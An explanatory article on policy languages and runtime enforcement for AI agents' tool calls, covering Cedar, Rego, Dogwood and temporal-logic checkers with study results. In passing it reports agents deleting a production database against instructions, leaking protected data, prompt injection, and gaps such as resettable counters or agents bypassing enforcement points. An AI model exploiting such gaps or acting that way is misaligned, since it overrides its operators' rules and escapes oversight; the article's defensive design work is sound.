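# Temporal, quantitative and context-dependent security rules in policy languages for AI agents

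## What is a policy language for AI agents?

A policy language for AI agents is a formal language for writing rules that a program can check to allow or deny an agent's actions. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool can be a payment service, a mail server, a customer database or anything else the surrounding software lets the model use. The model itself only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a request, known as a tool call, that contains the tool's name and its arguments, such as an order number and a refund amount. Ordinary software then runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step.

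People who work on AI use the word "policy" for many things. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) collects examples that range from data-protection law to the tone a chatbot should keep, and notes that in reinforcement learning a trained model is itself a "policy". Policy languages cover only rules precise enough for a program to check, such as "Refunds must stay under $500" but not "Be fair to customers".

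### Rules in the prompt and rules outside the model

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it into the prompt, the instructions the model receives before it starts work. This reduces violations, sometimes greatly. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 requests meant to provoke violations of company rules, such as those on amount limits or access to other people's records. Without the rules in its prompt, the agent carried out a forbidden call in over 98% of these episodes. With the rules, this fell to 13–15%, but the agent also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. The reduction was smaller in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), where rules in the prompt cut violations from 286 of 300 risky cases to 122. That prompt contained only high-level rules and left out the facts an agent would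 need to apply them, which probably explains some of the remaining violations.

Neither figure is near zero, which is to be expected because a rule in a prompt is more text for the model to process, alongside the user's request and whatever the tools return. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a platform for running agents, and its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that language models do not reliably separate commands from data. An attacker can therefore plant an instruction in an email or web page that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. The model can also make a mistake. Baracaldo calls rules that depend on the model's cooperation "Pretty Please" enforcement, and she blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing.

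The tools an agent calls often don't check whether it is following the rules. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline help desk whose cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, including those that the airline's written rules protect from cancellation. With GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message, so someone reading the transcript would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers then placed four small checks in front of the tools, each of which compared a proposed change with the database and one written rule. The small model's task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, almost entirely because of one check. The checks also stopped calls in 43 of 250 trials with the stronger GPT-5.2. However, a check outside the model enforces its rule even when the rule is bad, and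 one of the four was right only 5% of the time when it fired.

Such checks need an enforcement point, a place outside the model where software holds every tool call until the policy engine, the program that evaluates the rules, returns a decision. This division between deciding and enforcing is much older than AI agents. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) traces it to the "policy decision points" and "policy enforcement points" of conventional access control, and to the reference monitor, a security component that must check every access, resist tampering and be simple enough to verify. Checking every access matters most for agents, because an agent that also holds the payment service's password and can reach the service directly can bypass the enforcement point.

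Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, measured what an enforcement point adds to a prompt. They work at the data company Redpanda, which has a production version of the system they tested. Agents on four models worked through 71 tasks in mock-ups of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. Some agents had no rules about handling data, some had six rules in the prompt, and some had the same prompt rules plus an enforcement point that applied rules written in Cedar, a policy language from AWS. A trial failed if protected data reached the model or the final answer, or if a forbidden change went through.

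| Share of trials | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and enforcement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial failed | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent did the requested job (graded by a model) | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

Putting the rules in the prompt mostly changed the agents' final answers. Exact protected values appeared in 27.5% of those answers without rules and in 3.7% with them, while the agents' use of tools hardly improved. The enforcement point did change tool use, but the agents finished less work. It is hard to estimate from this how much work would be lost in ordinary office use, because the researchers chose tasks where the rules ought to intervene, and in 12 of the 71 tasks the rules denied the requested operation or held it for approval. In the few failures that remained, an agent worked out a hidden email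 address from a person's name and the company's usual address format, then wrote it in its answer. The enforcement point could not block the address because no tool call contained it.

### From a tool call to a decision

AWS's agent platform, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, has had a policy component in general release since March 2026. Administrators attach a policy engine to a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the gateway enforces the policies. AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of a customer-service agent that tries to refund $450 on order 12345.

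The gateway receives the tool call together with a token that identifies the user behind it. From these it builds an authorization request with four parts:

- The principal is whoever is asking. Here it is user-123, with the username "refund-agent", both taken from the token.
- The action is the operation, here the refund tool.
- The resource is the thing the action is directed at. In many systems this would be a file or an account, but in AgentCore it is always the gateway itself.
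- The context holds further facts, here the order number and the amount of 450.

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the gateway derives this vocabulary automatically from its list of tools, so that every tool becomes one action and every argument has a declared type. The policy engine then compares the request with the rules. In simplified form, the rule for refunds is:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
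when { principal.username == "refund-agent" && context.input.amount < 500 };
```

The username matches, the action matches and 450 is less than 500, so the engine returns "allow" and the gateway passes the call to the refund tool. If the agent had asked for $500 or more, the condition would have failed, the engine would have returned "deny" and the tool would not have run. The username comes from the token, which the model cannot alter, but the amount comes from the model, which may have misread the order or followed a planted instruction. The engine rejects any amount outside the limit, whatever the cause.

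Cedar can deny the $500 refund without a rule against large refunds, because by default it denies any request that no rule permits. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* notes that an engine with no policies denies everything. Policy writers can also write rules that begin with "forbid". *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) defines how permit and forbid rules combine. The engine finds every rule whose conditions hold for the request. It returns "allow" if these rules include at least one permit and no forbid, and "deny" otherwise.

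Suppose the company adds a rule that forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A $450 refund on a four-month-old order now matches both the permit rule and the forbid rule, and the engine denies it, whichever rule comes first in the file. Because no permit can override a forbid, a security team can add a forbid rule without reading every permit that other departments have written.

Other organisations describe tool calls in much the same way. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, is drafting a common way to translate agents' tool calls into subject, action, resource and context, as it explains in *Getting Cozy with COAZ*.

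The main alternative to Cedar is Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. Rego grew out of Datalog, a database query language, and has a wider scope than Cedar. Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy* lists rate limits, network routes and the placement of software on servers among the things a policy may govern. A Rego rule works on structured data that arrives with the query or that administrators have loaded beforehand, and it can also fetch data from another service during evaluation. It can return a list of reasons, a number or a table, as well as "allow" or "deny". This flexibility means more work for the policy author, because Rego has no built-in permit and forbid. In the example in CodiLime's *Why Use Open Policy Agent for Your AI Agents*, the policy author has to state explicitly that the default answer is false. Rego is also slower. Cutler and colleagues,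 most of them at AWS, timed both languages on three sample applications and found Cedar between 42.8 and 80.8 times faster. Microsoft's agent toolkit accepts both languages, so an organisation need not choose one for all its agents.

### Stateless and stateful rules

The refund rule is stateless, meaning its verdict depends only on the request and the data supplied with it. If the agent requests the same $450 refund ten times, the engine allows it each time, and the company pays out $4,500 even though no single request exceeded the limit.

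The verdict of a stateful rule, such as "no more than $1,000 in refunds per day", also depends on earlier actions or on stored quantities that change. An engine can evaluate such a rule only if somebody keeps a record of them. A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls and their results, and a session is the group of tool calls whose history is available to a rule. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that in AgentCore, the calling software attaches a session ID to each request, and the engine considers only events recorded under that ID. Policy authors write these rules in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that adds conditions on past events.

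Whether a rule is stateless or stateful depends on what counts as data supplied with the request. AgentCore supplies the current time, so ordinary Cedar can express a rule against refunds outside office hours. *Cedar Authorization* describes how Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, counts how often an agent has used a tool and passes the count to the engine as context. A Cedar rule can then permit an email only while the count is below five. The rule is still stateless, because the same request with the same count always gets the same verdict. The toolkit keeps the count, and the engine cannot check whether it is correct. OpenFGA's *Policy Engines vs. Relationship Engines* says that Cedar and Open Policy Agent both normally work this way, with a stateless engine and data supplied by the caller.

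The most basic reason Cedar's designers left past events out of its rules is that the same request, with the same rules and data, must always get the same decision. Cedar ensures this by preventing rules from writing to a database, contacting another service or changing a stored value. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) notes that auditing relies on this property. An auditor who wants to know why the engine denied a refund last March needs only the request, the rules and the data supplied at the time, not a record of what the agent did earlier that day. Rego gives a weaker assurance when a rule fetches data from another service during evaluation, because that service may return something different the next time.

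Stateless decisions are also fast. Cedar has no general loops and no history to search, and AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that decisions typically take less than a millisecond. The engine also indexes rules by principal and resource so that it can evaluate only those that could apply. This made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average in tests by Cutler and colleagues. Speed matters more for an agent than for a person clicking through a form, because one task may involve dozens of tool calls and each waits for a decision at the enforcement point.

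Software can analyse stateless rules mathematically because their verdicts depend only on the request and its data. It can translate a set of Cedar rules into a logical formula and prove statements about every possible request, for example that a rewritten set allows exactly what the old one allowed. Cutler and colleagues report that constructing and solving such a formula took an average of 75.1 milliseconds for their sample policies. They designed Cedar to be expressive, fast, safe and open to analysis, and they describe expressiveness as in tension with the other three goals.

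## Which security requirements can a rule about a single request not express?

Take an invented financial firm that uses a team of AI agents to pay its suppliers. The agents can read files, ask a manager for approval, make payments, write to an audit ledger and send messages. The firm also advises clients on company deals and has staff who trade shares, and it must keep news of the deals from the traders. Its management has written eight rules for the agents:

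| | Rule | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A payment needs an earlier approval of the same payee and amount. | Order of actions, with matching details |
| 2 | An approval lapses after one hour, and no agent makes more than three payments in any five minutes. | Time window and count |
| 3 | The agent enters any payment above $10,000 in the audit ledger within 60 seconds. | Obligation: a duty with a deadline |
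| 4 | The team's payments stay within $50,000 in any 24 hours, across all its agents. | Running total shared by several agents |
| 5 | An agent whose task has become unusually risky stops and reconsiders. | Risk threshold, with a response other than allow or deny |
| 6 | A message that probably contains personal data does not leave the company. | Uncertain judgement about content |
| 7 | An agent makes a payment only if the user's task calls for it. | Dependence on the task |
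| 8 | Files on a client under a deal embargo do not reach trading staff. | Dependence on facts about the organisation and on where information has gone |

A stateless rule cannot express a requirement if the right verdict can change while the request and the data supplied with it stay the same. Suppose an agent asks to pay $9,000 to a supplier called Northgate. Rule 1 allows the payment if a manager approved $9,000 for Northgate ten minutes ago, but forbids it if the manager approved only $900 or never replied. The tool call is identical in every case, so an engine that receives only the tool call must always return the same verdict and will sometimes be wrong.

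The limits on the number of payments and on the team's daily total also fail this test, because the right verdict depends on what the agents have already paid. Rule 7 fails it too, because the same $9,000 payment is right if the user asked the agent to settle Northgate's invoice and wrong if the user only wanted a list of unpaid invoices.

Rules 3 and 6 are difficult for other reasons. When an agent asks to pay $12,000, no fact about the past or present settles whether the ledger entry will appear within 60 seconds. The personal-data rule needs only the message and its recipient, which are both in the tool call, but somebody has to decide what counts as personal data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that the meaning of words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depends on context, and that formal policy languages cannot express them. A list of names, for instance, may be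 a conference programme or a list of patients. This is true of a rule that has to recognise the content by itself, but a separate classifier can estimate how likely a message is to contain personal data, and an ordinary rule can compare that estimate with a limit.

Even the approval rule (rule 1) has several parts. According to *VIGIL* (2026), which introduces a language for checking agents' recorded behaviour, such rules repeatedly have to pick out the relevant steps, constrain their order and require two steps to share the same value. In rule 1, the steps are approvals and payments, the approval has to come first, and the payee and amount have to match. If a language could express the order but not the match, a manager's approval of a $90 taxi fare would permit any later payment.

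### Violations that no single step reveals

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that the breaches organisations worry about, such as data leaks, are properties of sequences of actions. For example, an agent that reads a customer database and then emails an outside address may have leaked the data. Neither action is wrong by itself, so checking each one separately would not reveal the possible leak.

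The paper defines an agent's path as the list of its steps so far, each with a type, an input and an output. A policy takes four inputs: the agent's identity, the path, the next action the agent proposes, and a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The policy returns the probability that the action would violate it, although most of the paper's examples return only 0 or 1. In access control as the paper describes it, the decision usually depends only on the agent's identity and the type of action.

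That description fits a list of permitted tools better than it fits Cedar. A Cedar rule can also check the arguments of the proposed action, for example to cap a refund at $500. Cedar still has neither the path nor the shared record, so the argument applies to it too, but to fewer rules.

Kaptein and colleagues give eight sample policies and list the inputs each one needs. Three, including a rule that every agent must have a documented owner, need only the agent's identity. The other five need the path. These include a limit on the number of steps, a rule that a check for personal data must come before any access to it, and a rule that high-risk agents need human approval before acting outside the organisation. Two of the five also need the shared record.

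One of those two is an information barrier at a financial institution, where one agent works for the advisers and another for the traders. The advisers' agent reads about a pending deal and then hands a task to the traders' agent. The reply may contain related information that the advisers' agent should not hold together with the deal data, even though both agents stayed within their permissions. The embargo in rule 8 can fail similarly. One payments agent reads the client's file and passes a summary to a second agent, which includes it in a message to a trader. An engine that checked only the second agent's path would find no embargoed file.

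Kaptein and colleagues examine five safeguards that organisations already have and conclude that none can enforce a rule that depends on earlier actions. Prompts make violations rarer but cannot block them. Access control can block an action, but an agent that needs to read the database and send email for its work has the permissions it needs to leak data. An agent that can write code could tamper with checks inside its own code. A content filter can find a social security number in an email, but it has no information about the confidential files the agent read beforehand.

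Human approval is the hardest of the five to dismiss, since a reviewer can look through everything the agent has done. Kaptein and colleagues argue that approval is a step in the path, and a policy still has to specify when the agent must ask, what the reviewer sees and which later actions the approval allows. A large number of agents will also produce more requests than people can properly review. Their own sample policy checks only whether a human approval appears somewhere in the path, so an approval for one payment would also allow a different one.

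The paper contains no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this kind. The central claim is a matter of logic and does not need an experiment, but the argument does not show how many real rules depend on an agent's history.

### Delegation, outcomes and other gaps

History is only one of the things missing from current policy languages, according to Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. The proposed architecture makes each decision in one place, the first "plane", and carries it out through four others: the network, the identity system, the machines on which agents run, and the data stores. Tallam lists five things a policy language for this architecture would have to express, and says that no current language meets all of them without extension:

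- Conditions on a whole chain of delegation. A user may delegate to a planning agent, which delegates to another agent, and a rule might permit a payment only if everyone in the chain has the right to make it.
- The removal of permissions partway through a session, such as "for the rest of this session, the agent may not send anything outside the company".
- Outcomes other than allow and deny. Tallam names six: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the arguments, defer until a condition holds, and roll back an action already taken.
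- Conditions on earlier events in the session, such as a ban on an action once the agent has read a finance document.
- Separate instructions for the network, the identity system, the machines and the data stores, all derived from one decision.

The payments firm's approval rule and spending limits need conditions on earlier events. Rule 5, which makes the agent stop and reconsider when a task is risky, needs an outcome other than allow and deny. None of the eight rules covers delegation, but it would matter if one agent could hand a payment to another agent with wider permissions.

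The size of these gaps depends on the language. Dogwood can express conditions on session history. A Rego rule could return "escalate" with a manager's name, although other software would have to act on it. It can also check every item in a list, such as a delegation chain if the caller supplied one. Tallam accepts that Cedar and Rego each cover part of what is needed.

### How many rules fit a simple language?

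Two studies that counted rules give opposite impressions. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a control system for agents in which each rule originally compared one field with one value, as in "the cost is below $5". This grammar could express only 3 of the 49 policies Chernov tested, all of which other people had written.

The 49 policies come from the library of Gatekeeper, a tool that applies Open Policy Agent to Kubernetes. Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs in isolated packages called containers, and each policy determines whether Kubernetes should accept a proposed configuration. The policies are used in production, but they do not concern AI agents. Most did not fit Chernov's grammar because they apply to every item in a list. A typical policy requires every container's image (the file it starts from) to come from an approved repository. For the payments firm,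 the equivalent would be a rule that every payee in a batch payment must be on the list of suppliers.

Of the 49 policies, 45 range over a list in this way. Chernov added the quantifiers "all" and "any", a test for list membership and a negated match, and the grammar then covered 28 policies. The other 21 needed counting, summing or general text patterns.

Some policies that seemed to fit still led to wrong verdicts at first, in 5 of 42 test cases, all involving exemptions. For example, a policy might forbid privileged containers unless their image is on an exemption list. Both conditions must apply to the same container, and the grammar could not require that until Chernov extended it again. The approval rule has a similar problem across two requests, because the payment must go to the payee who was approved.

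Chernov also examined 35 conditions from Cedar's published example policies, and only 8 fitted the extended grammar. The most common obstacle was comparing the attributes of two different entities, which affected 24 of the 35.

These figures apply to Chernov's grammar, not to the languages organisations use. Gatekeeper can evaluate all 49 policies and Cedar all 35 conditions, because users wrote them in those languages. The features missing from Chernov's grammar also concern only a single request. The study is good evidence that real rules need more than simple comparisons even when they don't depend on history, but it gives no figure for rules about sequences.

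Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, did test rules about sequences. Their system checks agents' workflows before deployment, and can also monitor them while they run, against rules in a small temporal language. The language has seven forms:

- a plain ban
- "if A happens, B must follow before A happens again"
- "if A happens, B must follow within a given number of steps"
- "if A happens, B and then C must follow"
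- "A must hold at every step until B happens"
- two rules joined by "and"
- two rules joined by "or"

All 15 policies in the study fitted these forms. One requires human review after an agent drafts an email, and another requires the agent to anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it. But the researchers wrote the policies themselves and made sure the set included every form, so the fit is weak evidence about the rules organisations have. They based several policies on outside standards, including the EU's data-protection law, and they acknowledge that 15 policies from one group are not a survey of requirements. Three of the 15 are plain bans that a stateless rule can enforce, such as a ban on deleting a database table.

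The language could not express most of the payments firm's rules. It measures deadlines in steps, not seconds. Its events contain the tool's name and a few labels but no payee or amount, so a rule cannot match an approval to a payment. It also has no operator for referring to past events, which causes a problem in one of the researchers' own examples, a rule about approval for software deployments. As written, the rule requires an approval to follow each deployment, so an agent that deployed first and obtained approval afterwards would comply.

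### Supplying the missing fact with the request

An application can often get around these limits by working out the missing fact and passing it to a stateless engine. Before each payment, the firm's software could search its records for an approval of the same payee and amount that is less than an hour old, and add the result to the context. The Cedar rule is then very short:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"make_payment", resource)
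when { context.matching_approval };
```

Software can turn any requirement about the past into a condition on the present request if it computes the right summary of the past. The design of Kaptein and colleagues relies on this. At each step, their engine updates a few values instead of rereading the whole path. These values include the highest sensitivity of any data so far, whether an approval has occurred, and the number of steps. They report that such values are enough for all eight of their sample policies. The payments firm needs a longer summary, because a yes or no leaves out whom the manager approved and for how much.

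Decisions also stay reproducible, as with any Cedar rule. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control system that takes a snapshot of the system's state for each decision and records a fingerprint of the snapshot with the result.

Tallam rejects the approach as "a correctness and performance pathology, not a solution", but offers no measurements against it. Fatmi's prototype, built at a company that develops the system, suggests that speed may not be a problem. On an ordinary workstation with 256 policies and a 64-kilobyte state, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 9.61 milliseconds. Tallam estimates that a typical agent action takes between 100 milliseconds and several seconds. However, Fatmi's timings exclude collecting the facts, which could be slow if the application had to search a long record before every payment. Tallam also recommends a similar design,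 with an existing language for the part of the decision that concerns a single request and a stateful layer around it.

The objection about correctness is stronger. The Cedar rule above contains one field name. The application's code matches the payees, enforces the one-hour limit and checks that a manager gave the approval, so someone who reads only the policy will not see these checks. Cedar's analysis tools can prove that this rule never permits a payment when `matching_approval` is false, but not that the application sets the field correctly.

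The email limit in Strands Agents, "below five", can mean four emails or five, depending on how the code counts them. According to the documentation, only successful calls increase the count, so an agent attempting its fifth email would have a count of four, and the rule would permit it. But a comment in the documentation's example says that the engine permits four emails and denies the fifth, which would be right if the count already included the current attempt.

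For each of the payments firm's rules, the application would have different work to do:

| Rule | Fact the application could supply | Work left to the application |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier approval | Whether a matching approval exists | Record approvals and compare payees and amounts |
| 2. Time limits | Age of the approval; the agent's payments in the last five minutes | Keep reliable timestamps and recount for every request |
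| 3. Ledger entry | None at the time of payment | Run a timer and respond to a missed deadline |
| 4. Team budget | The team's total over 24 hours | Keep one total for agents that may pay at the same moment |
| 5. Risky task | A risk score | Calculate the score and make the agent reconsider |
| 6. Personal data | Probability that the message contains it | Run a classifier on every outgoing message |
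| 7. User's task | Whether the task calls for the payment | Work this out from what the user wrote |
| 8. Deal embargo | Embargo status, the recipient's department and the files behind the message | Follow information from file to agent to message |

The ledger rule is the only one that a policy engine cannot enforce even when it is supplied with the relevant facts. The engine decides only when it receives a request, and an agent that never writes the ledger entry sends no request. The application could block the agent's next payment while an entry is overdue, but the agent would already have missed the deadline and may never make another payment.

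The team budget is difficult to enforce because the team's total spending can change between the calculation and the payment. Suppose the team has spent $25,000 when two agents each ask to pay $20,000. If the application passes the same total with both requests, the engine allows both and the team ends up at $65,000. This is stale authorization, which means acting on an "allow" after the facts that justified it have changed. Per-agent counts, such as those Strands Agents stores with each agent's state, don't help either, because a limit on one agent does not limit the team.

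It also matters who can change the stored facts. Strands Agents has a function that clears the counters behind its limits, so any code that can call it can lift a limit. If the record is in the agent's own process and the agent can run code there, the agent could alter it. The firm would have to keep its records of approvals and payments where the agents cannot directly change them.

Dogwood moves much of this work from the application into the policy engine. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's interpreter translates each condition on past events into an ordinary Cedar context field and fills it in from the recorded events before Cedar makes its decision. The policy author writes the condition in the policy, and AWS says developers no longer need to track events in the agent's or the tools' code. The organisation running the engine must still keep the record accurate. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's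 developers call for trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between different customers' histories. In AgentCore, the calling software can also reset any count by starting a new session, which begins with an empty history.

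## How can a rule require that one action come before another?

Linear temporal logic is the usual starting point for rules about order. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 as a way to reason about programs. An ordinary logical statement, such as "this call is a payment", is true or false at one step of a trace. Temporal logic adds operators that refer to other steps. Four of them cover most rules about order:

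| Operator | True at the present step if |
|---|---|
| previously A | A is true at some earlier step |
| A since B | B is true at some earlier step, and A is true at every step between that one and the present one |
| always A | A is true at the present step and at every later one |
| eventually A | A is true at the present step or at some later one |

Suppose a manager can withdraw an approval. When an agent asks to pay, the condition "no withdrawal since approval" is true only if the manager approved earlier and has not withdrawn the approval since. The condition "previously approval" would still be true after a withdrawal.

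Pnueli's logic describes programs that may run forever, such as operating systems, so its traces have no last step. An agent's session ends, so its trace is finite, and "eventually A" is false if the trace ends before A happens.

### The approval rule as a formula

Rule 1 of the payments firm says that a payment needs an earlier approval of the same payee and amount. As a formula:

```
for every payee p and amount a:
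always ( pay(p, a) → previously approve(p, a) )
```

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". The event approve(p, a) is a request to which the manager answered yes, since a request alone approves nothing. Here are two short traces:

| Step | Passing trace | Failing trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read the invoice | read the invoice |
| 2 | approve(Northgate, 9000) | approve(Northgate, 9000) |
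| 3 | pay(Northgate, 9000) | pay(Westbrook, 9000) |

At steps 1 and 2 the agent pays nobody, so the left side of the arrow is false and the condition holds automatically. At step 3 of the passing trace, p is Northgate and a is 9,000. Step 2 contains an approval with the same two values, so the condition also holds at step 3. At step 3 of the failing trace, p is Westbrook, and no earlier step contains an approval for a payment to Westbrook, so the condition is false and the trace breaks the rule.

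The variables p and a match each payment to an approval for the same payee and amount. Without them the formula would be "always (pay → previously approve)", and both traces would pass. The firm could instead write a separate formula for each payee and amount, but it would need a new one for almost every invoice.

The payee and amount also have to match the same approval. Suppose the firm split the rule into one formula that matches payees and another that matches amounts. If a manager had approved $900 for Northgate and $9,000 for Westbrook, an agent could pay Northgate $9,000, because the first approval would satisfy the payee formula and the second would satisfy the amount formula.

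In an experiment with *VIGIL*, the language for checking agents' recorded behaviour, the system detected 95.8% of the violations in a set of agent runs when it had all the recorded arguments. Without the arguments, rules could refer to kinds of action but not to the values in them, and the system detected 63.9%.

### Blocking a call or grading a finished run

A policy engine has to decide before the trace is complete, which limits the formulas it can enforce. When an agent proposes a payment, the engine adds that step to the trace so far and evaluates the rule. It can settle the approval rule at that point, because the rule depends only on earlier steps and no later step can repair a payment made without approval. It can't always settle the ledger rule, "always (pay → eventually ledger entry)", because the entry may still come after the engine has decided.

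According to *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), software can enforce a rule during a run only if some unfinished trace violates the rule no matter how the run continues. The approval rule meets this condition, and the ledger formula does not.

A formula that fails the test can still grade a finished run. AgentLTL therefore uses one set of formulas for three purposes: to score completed traces, to block calls while the agent works, and to reward a model during training. Each formula has a weight, and the score is the share of the total weight that the trace satisfies:

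```
score = 1 − (weight of violated formulas ÷ weight of all formulas)
```

The benchmark has 12 workflow patterns built from structures such as loops and branches, in which agents combine arithmetic tools with meaningless names such as "tool_a". A correct run takes between 2 and 50 tool calls. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models, with 360 runs per model in each setting. Without enforcement, every model did worst on the overall order of its calls, where pass rates ranged from 11% to 69%. The models chose the right branch and arguments far more often.

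In one enforcement setting, AgentLTL blocked a violating call and warned the model, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. The average score rose for five of the seven models, most for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.596 to 0.867, and fell slightly for the other two, which had scored well without enforcement. The share of correct final answers rose by 1.9 percentage points on average, and runs became longer.

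A stricter setting ended the run after three violations of the same formula. Under this setting, three models scored lower than with no enforcement, probably because a run that stops early leaves required steps undone. An organisation that blocks calls therefore also has to decide what the agent may do next.

The training experiment used the score as half of the reward for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The other half came from correct answers and similarity to a reference trace. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and the compliance score from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. These changes can't be attributed to the compliance score alone, since it was only half of the reward. The trained model still committed violations that an enforcement point would have to block.

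AgentLTL's built-in predicates are poorly suited to the approval rule. "Before" compares the first call of one tool with the first call of another, so one early approval would satisfy it for every later payment. Other predicates look at arguments, but they check only whether a matching call occurs anywhere in the trace. The firm would have to write its own test in code, which the language permits.

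### Six common forms

VIGIL can express the match directly. Its policy authors rarely write temporal formulas, because the language has six ready-made forms that correspond to them. The examples here come from the payments firm:

| Form | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | A never happens | No agent deletes a ledger entry |
| Precedence | A happens only after B | A payment needs an earlier approval |
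| Response | B follows every A | A ledger entry follows every payment |
| Bounded response | B follows every A within a set number of events | The ledger entry comes within the next three events |
| Resolution | By the end, B has settled the latest A | An agent has checked the final version of a payment list |
| Until | After A, C may not happen until B does | After a change to the supplier list, no payments until a manager confirms it |

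A rule ties two steps together by using the same variable in both, as with p and a in the approval rule. VIGIL turns each rule and the recorded events into one logical problem for an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If they cannot, the recorded events break the rule, and the solver's output identifies the call responsible.

The researchers tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs of agents doing office, operational and engineering tasks. They took some of the runs from an existing collection and made the rest with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They labelled 72 runs as breaking a written rule and 80 as not breaking one. They compared VIGIL with AgentSpec and Progent, which judge one proposed call at a time, and with a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, that read each run in full.

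| System | Violating runs detected (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The researchers translated the rules for AgentSpec and Progent as closely as those systems allowed, but deliberately gave them no memory of the trace. The gap therefore mostly reflects the value of that memory. It almost disappears on two other benchmarks, AgentDojo and SafeAgentBench, where a single call usually reveals the violation. VIGIL led the next best system on those benchmarks by 0.1 and 0.3 points on F1, a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms.

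Checking a trace took 0.27 seconds on average. The total was 4.38 seconds, because a language model first had to translate the written rules, which took almost all of the time. An organisation could translate its rules once and reuse the result. Because VIGIL judged recordings, the experiment does not show whether agents would have finished their work after a blocked call. VIGIL also missed violations inside scripts. One agent ran a script that wrote an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, but the trace contained only the call that started the script.

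### Replacing a forbidden call

Agent-C, a system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks each call before it runs and has the model write another if the call breaks a rule. Its main predicates are Before and After. In Agent-C's notation, the approval rule would look roughly like this:

```
before( make_payment(payee = p1, amount = a1), True,
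        f: request_approval(payee = p2, amount = a2),
        p1 == p2 && a1 == a2 && output(f) == "approved" )
```

The first line selects the payments the rule covers, and "True" means all of them. The remaining lines describe the earlier call that the rule requires. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic: for every step t where the agent makes a payment, there exists an earlier step t′ with an approval that meets the conditions. This is the same requirement as the temporal formula, with the step numbers written out.

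A rule can also depend on the current data behind a tool. In the retail tests, for instance, Agent-C checked a refund against the payment method stored with the order, which might not appear in the trace. This assumes that no other process changes the data in the meantime.

When the model has written a complete call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call. If the model's internal probabilities are accessible, Agent-C then generates a different call from the point where the discarded one began, but for a commercial model behind an online service it has to resend the whole prompt. If several attempts fail, the agent receives an error message instead of a tool result. *MENTOR* (2026), a newer system of this type, also advises the agent on how to proceed with its task.

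Kamath and colleagues tested agents with and without Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 in retail and 50 for an airline. A language model played the customer. In both conditions, the agents had the written rules in their prompts.

| Model and domain | Runs within the rules, without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
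|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Perfect compliance is expected when software blocks every call that breaks the benchmark's rules. Agents also completed more tasks, which is more informative. Part of that gain comes from counting a run as a failure if it finished the job by breaking a rule. But the gain also shows that agents could usually find a permitted way to continue.

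The evaluation of Agent-C also included 17 tasks per domain in which the customer wanted something forbidden, such as another person's order details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29.4% of the retail runs without Agent-C and in none of the retail runs with it.

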